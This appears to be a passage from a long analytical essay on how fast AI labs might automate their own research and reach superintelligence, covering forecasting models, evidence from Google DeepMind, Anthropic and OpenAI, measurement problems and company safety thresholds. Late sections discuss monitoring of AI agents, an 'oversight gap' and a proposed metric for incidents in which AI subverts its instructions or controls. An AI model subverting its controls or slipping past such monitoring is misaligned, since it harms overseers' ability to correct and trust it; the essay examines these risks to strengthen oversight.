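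The last two results agree closely, but they aren't independent, because both contain the same factor of 2.5. It comes from a survey of eight of the authors' friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company staffed entirely with its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed entirely with median ones. The authors took the square root, which is 2.5, on the grounds that real companies already employ some of the best people.

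The two highest multipliers depend on estimates from the same friends, who attributed a factor of 3.25 to research taste alone. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such jumps above the best human, and 3.25 × 3.25 is a little over 10, so the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. A further factor of 8 for the step to superintelligence gives 2,000.

This assumes that taste can improve far beyond the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the best researchers are far ahead of merely good ones, and that nothing suggests the best are at the limit. That seems a reasonable argument that some room for improvement remains, but it gives little indication of how much. They compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea and wonders how deep it gets miles from shore.

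### The slow corporation

Researchers find it hard to imagine working 30 times as fast, so Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, ask how much a lab would suffer if its staff were much slower. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute, measured in years of use of an H100, a common AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
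|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of a frontier lab | Mixed, as in a fast-growing frontier lab | The world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp represents a lab whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. They do 50 years of work in one calendar year, but have only a fiftieth of that year's compute for each year of work. SlowCorp's staff, by contrast, have an enormous number of chips but only one week to think about how to use them.

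Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. If slowing the staff down cuts progress by a factor of ten, speeding them up by a similar amount should increase it by at least roughly as much. Their best guess for AutomatedCorp is a factor of 20, close to the 25 that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave for the superhuman AI researcher, though Lifland worked on both estimates.

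The thought experiment is meant to test whether someone's beliefs are consistent. A person who thinks compute is the bottleneck, so automated researchers would add little, should also expect SlowCorp to do almost as well as NormalCorp, because it has just as much compute. But few people believe that SlowCorp's 800 ordinary researchers could do a year of a frontier lab's work in a week.

Both beliefs can be true if today's labs are at a special point, where losing researchers hurts a lot and gaining them helps only a little. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat farm, which would lose most of its harvest with a hundredth of its water but would hardly benefit from a hundred times as much. Labs might be in the same position if they have already found the right balance between staff and chips. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt this because the compute used in AI research grew more than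 ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025, and it would be surprising if the balance had been right throughout.

They also imagine aliens whose researchers are 50 times slower than ours. For the aliens, automating research would be like our step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, which almost everyone agrees is large. Without evidence about where the limits are, we can't rule out that we are in the aliens' position. I find no experiment in their argument that would settle this, and they say that experiments would be better evidence than intuition.

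### From human-only time to calendar time

For each step between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long the lab's human researchers would take without AI help or additional hardware, then divide that time by the multiplier.

The step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher would take people about 4 years. With a multiplier of 25 for the whole period it would take 4/25 = 0.16 years, or two months. With a multiplier of 5 it would take 0.8 years, or nearly ten months. The answer should lie between these, because the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 as the AI improves. If it rises exponentially with the share of the work done, then

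calendar time = (H/a) × (1 − a/b) / ln(b/a)

where H is the human-only time, a is the multiplier at the start and b is the multiplier at the end. For the first step this gives 0.4 years. The median in the authors' simulation is 0.3, partly because they allow a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher.

| Step | Human-only years (80% interval) | Years at the later and earlier multiplier | Simulated median in years (80% interval) |
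|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 (1.5 to 10), or 0 with 15% probability | 0.16 to 0.8 | 0.3 (0 to 0.95) |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 0.08 to 0.76 | 0.3 (0.04 to 56) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.16 (0.01 to over 100) |

The median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence is about a year. That is more than the sum of the medians for the three steps, because a long delay at any one step makes the total long. If the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, as in the *AI 2027* scenario, the median date for superintelligence would be April 2028. The 80 percent interval runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100, so the one-year median is easy to overinterpret.

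The calculation behind the 19 years shows why the intervals are so wide. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that each doubling of the total research done so far improves AI researchers by the same factor. They count 10 years of research up to an AI that matches the lab's median researcher, and guess that 5 more would produce one that matches the best. That would raise the total from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. The next gap is twice as large by definition, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 two more times, to 15 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 33.75 years. Subtracting the 15 years already done leaves about 19.

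The same calculation gives 2.3 years if the guess is 1 year instead of 5, and 394 years if it is 25. Uncertainty about this one number, which nobody has measured, therefore accounts for nearly all of the interval from 2.3 to 380 years.

### Separating coding from research taste

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with a more detailed model that includes growth in the lab's compute, limits on compute for experiments, and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. The model also treats coding and research taste as separate skills.

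Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that could replace a lab's entire coding staff, in the sense that the lab would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is easier to reach than the superhuman coder because the AI doesn't have to be 30 times as fast as the best human. The model also drops that requirement for the superhuman AI researcher. A higher milestone is the expert-dominating AI described earlier, which matches top human experts in nearly every field. The project warns that its conversion from research skill to general ability is very rough.

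Coding and taste need separate treatment because coding reaches its limit much sooner. Lifland said on AXRP that in the new model, unlimited coding labour would make research only about 15 times as fast. The lab could then code any experiment instantly but would still have to wait for chips to run it. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so a lab with five times better taste learns five times as much from the same chips. If the transition to superintelligence is very fast, Lifland expects taste to be the main reason.

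For progress to run away, each doubling of the multiplier has to take less time than the last. Whether better taste alone can achieve this depends on two numbers:

- m is how many times research taste doubles when software efficiency doubles once.
- β is how many times the total stock of research has to double for software efficiency to double once. It is higher when ideas are harder to find.

Each doubling takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before, so doublings get shorter if m is greater than β. In the model's median case, β/m is about 1.27, so each doubling takes 1.2 times as long. If the first took 12 months, the second would take about 14 and the third about 17.

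In the *AI 2027* forecast, the corresponding factor was about 0.7. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next two would take 8.4 and 5.9 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months. That can't literally happen, and Genewein and colleagues point out that in finite systems, growth of this kind normally flattens into an S-shaped curve long before that point. Nobody knows where the flattening would start for AI research.

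Using Lifland's estimates, doublings speed up through taste alone in 38 percent of the new model's simulations, and in 17 percent they speed up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*. When taste alone doesn't speed up doublings, a lab can still reach superintelligence because it keeps getting more chips, but it usually takes longer.

### How long the passage might take

The AI Futures Project published both the model's results with Lifland's estimates and his own view after allowing for what the model leaves out.

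| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland's main reason for the higher figures is that AI could also speed up chip design and production, and economic growth generally. These effects take longer than software improvements, so they matter more for the three-year figure. On AXRP he gave a median of two years and an 80th percentile of about ten.

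These forecasts start from automated coding, which could arrive well before AGI. Lifland's median for the time from the automated coder to expert-dominating AI is about 1.25 years. That suggests that going from there to superintelligence would typically take under a year, though subtracting medians gives only a rough estimate. It can be quite misleading, since his median dates for the first two milestones were three years apart, more than twice his median for the gap itself.

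The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mainly moved the expected start of the transition from automated coding to superintelligence earlier. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Their medians for expert-dominating AI also moved earlier, by about a year and a half.

A second revision, in the summer, changed the model of the passage itself. The AI Futures Project had previously assumed that a lab benefits from new algorithms at once. In the revised model, the lab first has to train a new AI model with them, which makes very fast passages less likely. But Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, because of early results from a new test. The project also made clear that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If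 governments or labs decided to slow down, the passage could take much longer without proving the forecasts wrong.

The summer revision also added a simpler way to predict when the automated coder will arrive, based on how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that AI made coding at leading labs 2 times as fast, that the amount by which this speedup exceeded 1 doubled every five months, and that a lab could do without human coders once the speedup reached about 20 times. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and points to the first half of 2028.

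### Is compute the bottleneck?

The most common objection to these forecasts is that AI research depends on experiments, which need chips. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an Epoch AI article by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argues that research contributes less to economic growth than people assume. It attributes about 10 percent of productivity growth to private research and development, and about half to workers having more capital.

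As Kokotajlo and Lifland point out in reply, that is weak evidence about the speed of research inside one lab, because most of AI's economic value could come from ordinary work even if automated research produced a superintelligence first. Erdil and Barnett's more direct objection is that a burst of software progress would soon run short of experiment compute and data, and would improve efficiency less than tenfold. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that they have already allowed for scarce compute, which is why researchers who are 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous get a multiplier of only 25. They also note that labs pay their best researchers extremely well, which would make little sense if progress depended almost entirely on chips.

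A reader commenting on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* gives a more specific version of the objection. The scarce resource may be experiments close to the size of the largest models, and their number has not grown ten-million-fold. Nobody could have developed today's reasoning models by experimenting only on models the size of GPT-2 (2019), because models that small weren't capable enough for the methods to show any effect. One reply in the same discussion is that a lab with very fast researchers could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments near that size. The lab would give up several years of progress from scale, but this might be worth it if research went fast enough. The objection still seems the strongest of those about compute, because it explains how past growth in compute could have helped so much without showing that small experiments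 are enough.

### Harder ideas and too many researchers

Even if compute is sufficient, each new idea may be harder to find than the last. In Forethought's 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether software could keep improving ever faster despite this. In models of this kind, the answer depends on r, the number of times the quality of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. On fixed hardware, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

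Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated that their own guesses implied an r of about 4. They reported that Davidson's estimate had fallen from 2 to 1.2, and that Erdil and Barnett thought r was probably near or below 1. Much of the disagreement is about how to measure progress. Researchers can fairly easily measure how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old model. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that this measure misses abilities the old algorithm could not have reached with any amount of compute, just as Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best programs. Their argument is a good reason to think the usual measurements are too low, but it doesn't show that r is 4.

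Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, rejects the assumption in most models that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements several times over. AI research has similar sequences of steps, and a million copies of an AI researcher also have to avoid repeating each other's work.

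The number of researchers a lab can use at once depends on its tools for dividing and coordinating work. In Trammell's model, the usual explosion occurs if those tools improve as fast as the research workforce grows. If they improve somewhat more slowly, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, automation may speed up growth without making it accelerate indefinitely.

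Trammell accepts that AI copies should be easier to coordinate than people, but he expects a large one-time gain from this, not an unlimited one. His objection is less serious for the new AI Futures model than for models that rely mainly on increasing the number of researchers, because better research taste makes each researcher more useful. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

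### How much the numbers can bear

The forecasts also depend heavily on intuition. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge this and argue that there isn't enough evidence to do without it. Writing the guesses down at least lets other people change them and see how the forecasts change. That is a fair reason to build the model, but it doesn't make the results more reliable. The surveys behind the most important numbers had between five and eight respondents for the questions about speed and skill.

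The change in the forecasts between April and December 2025 shows how fragile their results are. The April forecast's median case had runaway progress, but in December's, better research taste was no longer enough to cause it. Most of the difference came from a new method of estimating how quickly AI's research taste improves, based on how quickly AI had passed through the range of human ability on other tasks. In the AI Futures Project's December post, Kokotajlo wrote that disputes about how to model the transition from automated coding to superintelligence mattered more at that stage than evidence about particular numbers. He called the model the best available, but trusted its estimate of how long the transition would take less than its estimate of when it would begin.

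## What is known about how far AI labs have automated their own research

Forecasts of research speed-up rely on guesses partly because the labs hold most of the relevant evidence, though they published some of it in 2026. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automating AI research, describes two interpretations of the growing use of AI in labs. Some observers see it as a sign that full automation is coming, which could speed up progress sharply and make AI harder to understand and control. Others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. A high share of AI-written code is consistent with both views, so other evidence is needed to tell which is right.

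### Google DeepMind's October finding

*Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), Google's safety report on its new model of that name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". "End-to-end" refers to the whole process of producing a better model, so this finding allows for large gains at individual steps. The report also found that AI is taking over some components of the work, but humans remain involved.

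The company's code figures show how both findings can be true. According to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) ("AI is starting to improve itself. Are we really done for?"), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), AI completed 91.3 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind as of September. But only 11.9 percent of merge requests (proposals to add a change to the shared code) were fully autonomous. If both percentages describe the same set of changes, out of every 1,000, AI wrote 119 almost alone and 794 with human guidance, and people wrote 87.

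"Fully autonomous" here means that a person gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. The other 88.1 percent therefore includes changes for which a researcher typed three one-line corrections as well as those for which a researcher rewrote the core of the program by hand. Counting changes also gives a corrected typo the same weight as a new training method. A lab could automate nearly all of its small changes and still depend on people for the few that determine how good the next model is.

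Code shares from different sources are also hard to compare. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) traces the 75 percent figure to an April statement by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who said that it had been 50 percent the previous autumn. Both figures cover new code across Google, subject to engineers' approval, so DeepMind's 91.3 percent should not be read as a further rise from 75 percent. The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025. That standard is much looser than one that counts only code AI generated.

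The finding about speed doesn't depend on the share of code written by AI. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google's internal index of AI capability had been rising at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

### Whether Kavukcuoglu contradicted it

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he described recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) as a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

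Faisal (2026) explains in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that AI systems at the lab help researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and debug. Kavukcuoglu was describing this kind of help, not an AI that redesigns itself, and he did not claim that the process runs without people.

Both statements can be true because they make different comparisons. Google's report compares recent progress with the past trend. The claim that AI is a major factor compares recent progress with what the lab would have achieved without AI, as does the research progress multiplier. Suppose new ideas have become harder to find, so that without AI the lab would have progressed at only 80 percent of its earlier pace. If AI makes research 1.25 times as fast, progress returns to the old trend (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). The index then shows no acceleration, even though AI supplied a fifth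 of the progress.

Faisal reports that Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement with both the quality of the new models and their faster release, which partly conflicts with Google's earlier explanation that Argon's above-trend score came from compute and organisation. Kavukcuoglu may have been thinking mainly of the three Gemini 4 models that came after Argon. Google's report is stronger evidence than the interview, because it contains a definite claim about a quantity that Google tracks, while the interview contains no number. But both sources have an interest in the answer, since a finding of strong acceleration could require extra safeguards under Google's own safety policy, while a story about self-improving AI is good publicity.

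Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents already control part of the compute used to develop the next Gemini models. It would be very useful to know how large that part is, and whether the agents decide which experiments get chips or only start jobs that researchers have already chosen. An agent that decides which experiments get chips is exercising research taste, the skill that matters most for a fast passage to superintelligence in the AI Futures Project's model.

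### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its AI research as a whole is done by AI. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, also covers how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its compute.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Claude already leads 26% of internal AI R&D work"), from the Chinese technology site ITHome (IT之家), describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its own AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned a level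 of automation.

The levels come from an Epoch AI scale similar to the one for self-driving cars. It runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human intervention). At AL4, AI can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. In August 2026, Claude "led" about 26 percent of the work that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1 percent in February, but did none of it fully autonomously. More than 90 percent of the work was at the level of human-AI collaboration or higher.

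The rise since February is the most striking part, and a grader that was somewhat too generous in both months could not explain much of it. But the grader is a version of the system whose work it grades, and people who expect fast automation may not notice its mistakes.

A larger difficulty is that the share of work AI leads is a poor measure of research speed. Imagine a lab whose staff complete 100 tasks a month. Cheap AI agents then complete 35 more that nobody would have bothered with before, such as extra charts and rarely used tests. AI now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26 percent, even though the staff do the same work as before and the extra tasks may barely help. The index could be the same for another lab where AI leads 26 of the staff's usual 100 tasks and frees a quarter of the researchers for harder problems.

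Anthropic's statements about speed, such as its August estimate that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, are less precise. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that AI progress across the industry had clearly sped up since the summer, partly because AI was doing more of the work on its successors, as cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026) ("Rumours that Google is close to a breakthrough in recursive self-improvement") reports. His claim is hard to reconcile with Google's finding a month later, unless the speed-up was concentrated in other labs or Google's index was too coarse to detect a few months of faster progress.

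### A fourfold gain in productivity

A higher figure comes from Anthropic, which has apparently claimed that its Mythos model raised staff productivity fourfold. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, objects that it is unclear what Anthropic meant or how firmly the company believed it, and that almost nothing about the underlying survey is public. If the claim were true in the strongest sense, the author would expect far more capable AI much sooner.

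In its strongest sense, "four times as productive" would mean that each employee gets as much done as if they worked four times as fast. Staff would then have a quarter of the compute per hour of work, which would leave them at about 58 percent of full speed under Kokotajlo and Lifland's rule for scarce compute (a tenth of the compute gives 40 percent of the speed). Research would go 4 × 0.58 = 2.3 times as fast. Anthropic's own estimate in August, after further months of progress, was lower. The rule is only a rough guess, so the mismatch isn't decisive, but it suggests that the phrase meant something weaker, perhaps four times as much output on the tasks that suit AI best.

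Surveys with these problems can still influence safety decisions. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objects that Anthropic's survey of how staff used the model provides little evidence about overall risk, because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR also thought that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it. That possibility matters for any marker based on speed.

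Redwood Research still considers a careful survey of employees and managers one of the best ways to learn how much an unreleased model helps, since nobody else can use the model.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by 2028. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2028 goal alongside Demis Hassabis's 2025 prediction that an automated researcher was "a few years away".

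OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same month as its deadline for the intern, but the release of a strong model doesn't show that OpenAI met the goal. "Intern" could describe a system that plots results on request or one that completes a small project over a summer. OpenAI could make the goal testable by giving the system the projects of its last group of human interns and asking the interns' supervisors to judge the results without knowing who produced them.

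Passing such a test would not by itself make research much faster. If each project needs two hours of a senior researcher's time per week, a researcher who spends a 40-hour week only on supervision can handle 20 projects, however many copies of the intern the lab can run. AI writes 80 to 90 percent of the code at OpenAI, according to 虎嗅网, so the lab may already be short of people who can decide what to build and check that it works.

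### Why self-reported gains mislead

The best evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them comes from an experiment that METR published in July 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Without random assignment, the programmers would use AI on the tasks where they expect it to help, and those may be easier to begin with.

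The programmers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 percent.

Those programmers used tools from early 2025 on projects they knew extremely well, so the result is almost no guide to how much AI helps in late 2026. The study is still useful because it compared the programmers' beliefs about their speed with measurements, and they were wrong even about whether they had sped up or slowed down.

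METR then ran a larger trial with newer tools and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first study now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). New recruits took an estimated 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR did not trust these figures, because AI had become so useful that some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without it. Many participants also avoided submitting tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, which removed some of the tasks where it would have helped most. The true gain was therefore probably larger, and METR decided to change the trial's design.

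So self-reports exaggerated the gain in 2025, while by 2026 the more rigorous method probably understated it. A lab could avoid part of this problem by requiring a random sample of staff to do some tasks without AI, but it would lose some output.

Even someone with a perfect sense of time can give a misleading answer. Suppose an engineer used to complete 10 tasks a week and now completes 40. She truthfully reports that this week's work would once have taken her four weeks, so the survey records a factor of 4. But if she used to skip the 30 additional tasks because they weren't worth the effort, the value of her work may have risen by only 50%, and the lab's research would have gained much less than the survey result suggests.

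### Metrics for research automation

Chan and colleagues want labs and outsiders to track many indicators, because no single one measures automation well. Existing data come mainly from benchmarks, which mostly test software engineering and leave out the choice of research ideas. For some early evidence on that choice, Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts.

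The table lists the eleven metrics that appear in their recommendations. The last column combines those recommendations with what each measurement would require.

| Metric | What it could reveal | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations on AI research tasks | Whether AI is able to do the work | The company, and outside testers who have access to the model |
| Randomised comparisons of people and AI | How much AI really helps | The company, at considerable cost; outside researchers for released models |
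| Staff surveys | How much faster people think they work | The company; third parties could design the questions |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI directs research or only assists | The company, and a government through confidential reports |
| How researchers spend their time | Which tasks people have stopped doing | The company; third parties could supply the tracking software |
| Retrospectives on oversight | How many AI errors got past review | The company, with more effort than for most other metrics |
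| Incidents in which AI subverts its instructions or controls | Whether AI researchers are trustworthy | The company, and a government through confidential reports |
| Number of researchers | Whether AI is replacing people | The company; outsiders can estimate it |
| Distribution of compute | How much goes to internal research | The company, and a government through confidential reports; outsiders can estimate it |
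| Capital share of research spending | Whether spending is moving from staff to chips | The company, and a government through confidential reports |
| Lists of what AI has permission to do | How much authority AI has inside the lab | The company |

Outsiders can estimate only two of these metrics from public sources, the number of researchers and the distribution of compute, and both are among the least direct. For example, if a lab that spends $8 billion on chips and $2 billion on staff doubled its chip budget, its capital share would rise from 80 to about 89 percent. The share would rise by the same amount if chip prices doubled and the lab bought the same number of chips.

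Chan and colleagues also ask how automation affects oversight. They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight a lab needs and how much it achieves. Automation could widen the gap by producing more experiments and code than people can review, or narrow it because AI systems leave detailed logs that other AI systems can read. Chan and colleagues would be especially worried if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work.

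By Anthropic's count, its agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and software that checks actions before they happen blocked about 0.002 percent of them, or more than 20,000. IT之家 also reports that a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination and passes the 50 or so most serious to people. People therefore read about one flagged transcript in 2,000. That may be enough if nearly all the others are harmless, but readers can't tell from the count alone whether they are. If the number of agents doubled and the number of reviewers stayed the same, the ratio would fall to one in 4,000.

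AI could speed up research on making models more capable but do little for research on making them safe, because progress on safety is harder to measure. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest running evaluations and staff surveys for both kinds of research and comparing the results.

Companies that publish such numbers currently choose how to calculate them. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, so that they can monitor key metrics and report incidents. This would let people outside the company's control observe most of the measures in the table, provided that the evaluators can publish findings the company dislikes.

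### Signs visible from outside

People without such access have to judge a lab's automation by its behaviour. If a lab were successfully automating its research, its internal models might get further ahead of its public ones, and it might use more of its chips internally, hire fewer researchers and release models more often. Each of these can also happen for ordinary reasons.

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Faster research would produce such a gap, but so would a longer delay before release. Suppose a lab's models gain 10 points a year on some index and the lab releases each one six months after training it. Its best internal model is about 5 points ahead of its public one. That gap would grow to 10 points if the rate of progress doubled, or if the rate stayed the same but safety testing extended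 the delay to a year.

According to the Axios report, many employees at the two companies no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely, which is a reason to expect longer delays. The models may also be too expensive to offer to millions of customers. Outsiders could distinguish faster progress from slower release if labs disclosed when they finished training each model, which would be a small burden for them.

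If a lab moved compute from customers to internal work, customers might see tighter usage limits, higher prices or slower responses. This would be an important sign, because a lab with capable AI researchers has a strong reason to run as many as it can. But labs used much of their compute internally before AI could do research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. A large training run can also take chips away from customers for several months.

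Better software can raise the share of chips a lab uses internally without any change in strategy. Suppose a lab with 100,000 chips uses 60,000 to serve customers. If it then cuts the computation needed per request to a third while demand doubles, customers need only 40,000 chips, and the internal share rises from 40 to 60 percent. These customers would notice no shortage, so tight usage limits together with a rising internal share would be better evidence of a change in strategy than either alone.

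Hiring is the most ambiguous sign. Chan and colleagues point out that automation could lead companies to employ fewer researchers, but a lab might also stop hiring because it is short of money, rivals have outbid it for the people it wants, or it grew too fast the year before. Automation could just as well increase hiring for a time. If AI lets one good researcher direct the work of twenty, each such researcher becomes more valuable, and a lab may want more of them until AI can also do the directing. A freeze on junior posts combined with rising pay for senior researchers would fit partial automation better than a fall in total numbers would, although a lab that simply wanted experienced people would show the same pattern.

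Faisal notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models, Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, between 13 October and 18 November. Four launches in five weeks do not necessarily mean fast research, because the models offer different balances of speed and depth, and a company can develop such variants together and space out the launches. Labs can also derive smaller models from a large one with much less effort, release modest updates more often because competitors do, or sell one model under two names, as Anthropic does with Mythos and Fable. How much each new model improves on the best one before it is therefore better evidence of the pace of research than the number of launches.

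A stronger sign would be a lab whose models improved faster than before while its compute grew no faster and its research staff shrank. That would rule out most of these ordinary explanations, but the lab could still be copying discoveries made elsewhere. The sign would be strongest at a lab clearly ahead of all the others, but outsiders might not know it was ahead if it did not release its best models.

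## Thresholds in company policies, contracts and law

AI labs have promised to assess how fast their own research is going, which outsiders can only guess, and to act on what they find. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* each list abilities that call for stronger precautions, including AI research. None sets a threshold for superintelligence itself. The parties to one well-known contract tried to use the term AGI, and campaigners and US senators have tried to define superintelligence.

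### Three company thresholds for automated research

Each company has one test for what its AI can do and another for how fast its research goes.

| Company | Test of ability | Test of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version of July 2026) | Models could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers, at up to about five times the cost | AI capabilities improve at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research |
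| OpenAI, Critical level (version of April 2025) | A "superhuman research-scientist" agent | A new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind (wording of September 2025) | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | AI has made progress substantially faster than it was historically |

OpenAI also has a lower level, called High. A model reaches it if it helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

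The speed tests differ much more than they appear to. If a new generation of models took a lab 20 weeks to produce in 2024 and now takes 10, the lab has doubled its pace, which could be enough to meet Anthropic's test. To meet OpenAI's, it would have to get down to 4 weeks. Google's "substantially" could mean either.

If Anthropic's research staff cost $1 billion a year, a fleet of AI copies that could do all their work for up to $5 billion would meet the company's test of ability, even if no copy were better than a good human researcher. OpenAI requires superhuman ability, but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the company hasn't explained how this differs from the narrow superhuman performance that models already show.

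Google DeepMind revised its framework in April 2026, putting the research thresholds in the same section as those for misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked" levels below the critical ones in some areas. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers this an improvement but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little external accountability.

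### How Anthropic met its own threshold

Anthropic explains "double the rate of progress" with an example. A lab normally triples both its training compute and its algorithmic efficiency in a given period, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate would mean fitting two periods of progress into one, for a gain of about 81 times (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would usually not be enough, because they would still share the same chips.

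Anthropic wants to catch "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" but admits that this has been difficult to define. In February 2026 it described this as compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) ruled out that reading in April. In July it added that a steady rate of progress doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The July version was still current at the beginning of December.

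Anthropic's assessment changed within about ten weeks. On 1 September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the model's effect on the pace of internal research as in line with current trends. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces what happened next through the documents Anthropic filed for its stock market listing. In October the company wrote that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and in early November that it "may imminently meet" it. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

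One day before that announcement, Anthropic published the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged that the model did not meet the threshold. METR (2026), which tested the model before its release, also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. The system card and the announcement are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling that it either observes or expects. This rule makes sense because benchmarks show that progress has sped up only after the lab has done the research and trained the model, so a lab that waited for proof would always act late.

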